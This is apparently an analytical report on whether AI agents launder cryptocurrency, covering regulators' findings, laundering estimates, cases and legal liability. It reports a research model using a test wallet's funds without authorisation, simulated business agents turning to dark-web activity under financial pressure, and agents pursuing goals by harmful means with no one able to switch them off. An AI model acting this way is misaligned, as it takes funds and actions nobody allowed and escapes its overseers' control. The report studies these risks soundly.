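*2026 FATF Targeted Update Summarised* (2026), by the compliance software vendor 21 Analytics, covers the full report behind the announcement. It says that coding assistants and agents may help attackers find flaws in smart contracts. It also says that thieves can quickly split and move what they steal, but does not attribute this to AI. A quick reader could combine these points and wrongly conclude that FATF had found agents doing both.

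AUSTRAC, Australia's financial intelligence agency, makes the most direct claim. Its *Money laundering update 2026* lists "laundering scam proceeds" among the purposes for which criminals increasingly use AI, along with false identities and documents, but it does not describe a case. Several contributing agencies and companies thought that AI "may" automate ways of hiding money's origin and reduce the need for professional helpers.

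AUSTRAC's chief executive, Brendan Thomas, said when announcing the update that "in some cases, technology is automating what used to be manual laundering techniques". The remark came right after one about AI, but "technology" also covers ordinary scripts. AUSTRAC receives confidential reports from banks and probably knows of cases it cannot publish, so its judgement deserves some weight. Outsiders cannot tell whether those cases involve agents, chatbots or forged documents.

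There is also less independent evidence than the number of warnings suggests. FATF's *Horizon Scan* cites FinCEN's alert on deepfakes, and Alexe's article relies heavily on data from TRM. Several publications that repeat a concern may be based on only one or two sets of observations.

Official bodies often lack the data to assess money laundering by AI agents. In FATF's 2026 survey, as 21 Analytics summarises it, 58 of 66 jurisdictions considered cryptocurrency transfers directly between users a high risk, but only 31 of 133 said they collected enough market data to judge how common such transfers were. Jurisdictions without this data have little chance of estimating how many of the transfers AI agents made.

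### The scale of cryptocurrency laundering

According to Bloomberg Law's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026), the tracing company Chainalysis estimated that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025. The estimate does not measure how much of this laundering involved AI.

Chinese-language laundering networks handled $16.1 billion of the total, or about a fifth, through nearly 1,800 active wallets, an average of about $9 million per wallet. At this stage of the laundering, at least, the money passed through a fairly small number of high-volume wallets rather than many small ones. Customers may have split it up before it arrived, so the average does not rule out smurfing elsewhere.

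Even the total for the Chinese-language networks differs between firms. Warren's compilation cites a TRM report that they processed more than $100 billion, over six times Chainalysis's figure. The firms' 2025 estimates for all illicit cryptocurrency are much closer, at $158 billion from TRM and at least $154 billion from Chainalysis. The gap for the Chinese-language networks probably comes largely from different definitions of a network or of laundering, rather than from any large difference in what the two firms can see. An estimate of AI's share would be less certain than these totals because it would require a further uncertain judgement.

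### Cases since August

Two cases that became public around or after TRM's August report involve both AI and misused cryptocurrency, but neither shows an agent laundering the proceeds of a crime.

The first case is an ordinary theft by a person who consulted a chatbot. Stone (2026), in *Former FBI Agent Pleads Guilty to Stealing $2.47 Million in Crypto*, reports that Patrick Yaroch, a former FBI agent, pleaded guilty on 5 November to wire fraud and money laundering. He had used roughly 100 transfers to steal from wallets connected to 35 investigations. TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*, written after prosecutors charged him but before he pleaded guilty, describes him asking ChatGPT about leaving the country and reinvesting the proceeds.

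On the scale from the first section, ChatGPT was an adviser in this case. One person can easily make about 100 transfers by hand. The case is still useful as an example of evidence, because the link to AI came from a record of the conversation, and the ledger would have looked the same if he had asked a friend for advice.

In the second case, an AI system acted on its own, with no criminal involved. Schenck (2026), in *AI has graduated from hacking companies to stealing from crypto wallets*, describes an OpenAI research model that needed funds for a test in June and used a funded test wallet without authorisation, after considering whether this would be ethical. The incident involved taking funds rather than laundering them, but it raises the question of who is responsible when an agent makes a transfer that nobody ordered.

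### Agents that hold wallets

Marino and Juels cite an estimate that as many as a million AI agents already use blockchains. In the best-known case, people gave an agent called Terminal of Truths a wallet containing a joke cryptocurrency. The agent promoted the coin online until its holdings were worth more than $1 million. The case shows that an agent can acquire substantial funds without a job or a bank account, though it did not involve money laundering.

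Marino and Juels distinguish three ways such an agent could do harm. It could make a mistake, a criminal could misuse it, or it could pursue a legitimate goal by harmful means. For example, an agent told only to increase its holdings might start a pyramid scheme. They also worry about agents that run on decentralised networks, where there may be no company that can switch them off and no obvious person to prosecute.

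Their paper is a position paper and does not measure how often any of this happens. Even if nobody can switch an agent off, somebody wrote its software, started it and supplied its first funds. The agent may also need an exchange to turn cryptocurrency into ordinary money, and the paper identifies exchanges and custodial wallets as places where authorities can intervene. The authors want developers to test agents' ability to use blockchains before release and to extend existing fraud detection to agents' transfers.

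Simulations give some idea of how an agent with a lawful goal might turn to harmful methods. In *Claude Coke*, Hollbeck, Peters and colleagues (2026) had agents run simulated small businesses, many of which went bankrupt. Agents under financial pressure often chose harmful ways to recover money, including dark-web activity. The researchers repeated the tests in December 2026 with 16 newer models, including two with their refusals removed.

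The simulation result suggests that an owner who gives an agent a profit target and no limits should not assume it will stay within the law. It is not evidence that agents launder money in real businesses, because a simulation's designers decide how desperate the businesses' situations become and which harmful options are available.

### Who is responsible for an agent's transfers

An AI agent is not a legal person, so no court can convict it. TRM Labs expects investigators to look instead at whoever developed the agent, deployed it or profited, and at any company that knowingly provided infrastructure for a crime. Responsibility would depend on how much control each had, what they knew and how they benefited. TRM Labs sells investigative tools and cites no statute or judgment for this opinion, but the opinion follows familiar legal principles.

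In the simplest case, a criminal sets up an agent to launder stolen money. The agent is a tool, like a script, and the criminal's intent is the same with either. Proving who set up the agent is the difficult part. Investigators who once had to show that a suspect made a transfer may now have to show that the suspect configured the software that made it.

A company whose agent moves criminal money by accident may not have committed a money-laundering offence, because these offences usually require some knowledge or suspicion that the money is criminal. TRM gives the example of an agent that seeks the best return and, as a result, deals indirectly with a sanctioned party. Regulators could still ask whether the company had limited the agent's spending and counterparties, monitored it and recorded why it made each transfer. If it hadn't, that might count as negligence, or as something more serious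 if the company had deliberately avoided finding out.

Marino and Juels cite research suggesting that otherwise decent people behave less ethically when an AI agent acts for them. An owner who leaves an agent's instructions vague may profit from transfers they would have refused to make themselves.

If a thief takes over someone else's agent, the owner is mainly a victim, although customers who lost money might ask why the agent was so easy to take over. The ledger would show the same transfers in all three situations, so establishing guilt requires other evidence.

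Regulators have faced a related problem with financial software that supposedly has no one in charge. Unlock Blockchain reports that FATF's July 2026 guidance on decentralised finance tells regulators to ignore a project's description of itself and ask who has "control or sufficient influence" over it. Anyone who does may have to follow anti-money-laundering rules. The test determines regulatory duties rather than criminal guilt, and FATF did not write it for AI agents. But an owner who could stop an agent or change its instructions would presumably struggle to deny having control over it.

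The test has a gap because truly decentralised software remains outside FATF's standards. An American court exposed a similar gap when it ruled that the Treasury had no authority to sanction a mixer's self-running smart contracts. According to Warren's compilation, the sanctions cut the mixer's activity by 60% while they lasted, so removing them probably had an effect.

FATF directs regulators to the businesses around software that nobody controls. PYMNTS's *FATF Warns ‘DeFi’ Label Is Leaving Centralized Platforms Outside AML Rules* lists stablecoin issuers that can freeze tokens, exchanges that deal in ordinary money, and operators of the websites people use to access the software. An exchange can refuse a suspicious deposit without proving whether an agent or a person sent it.
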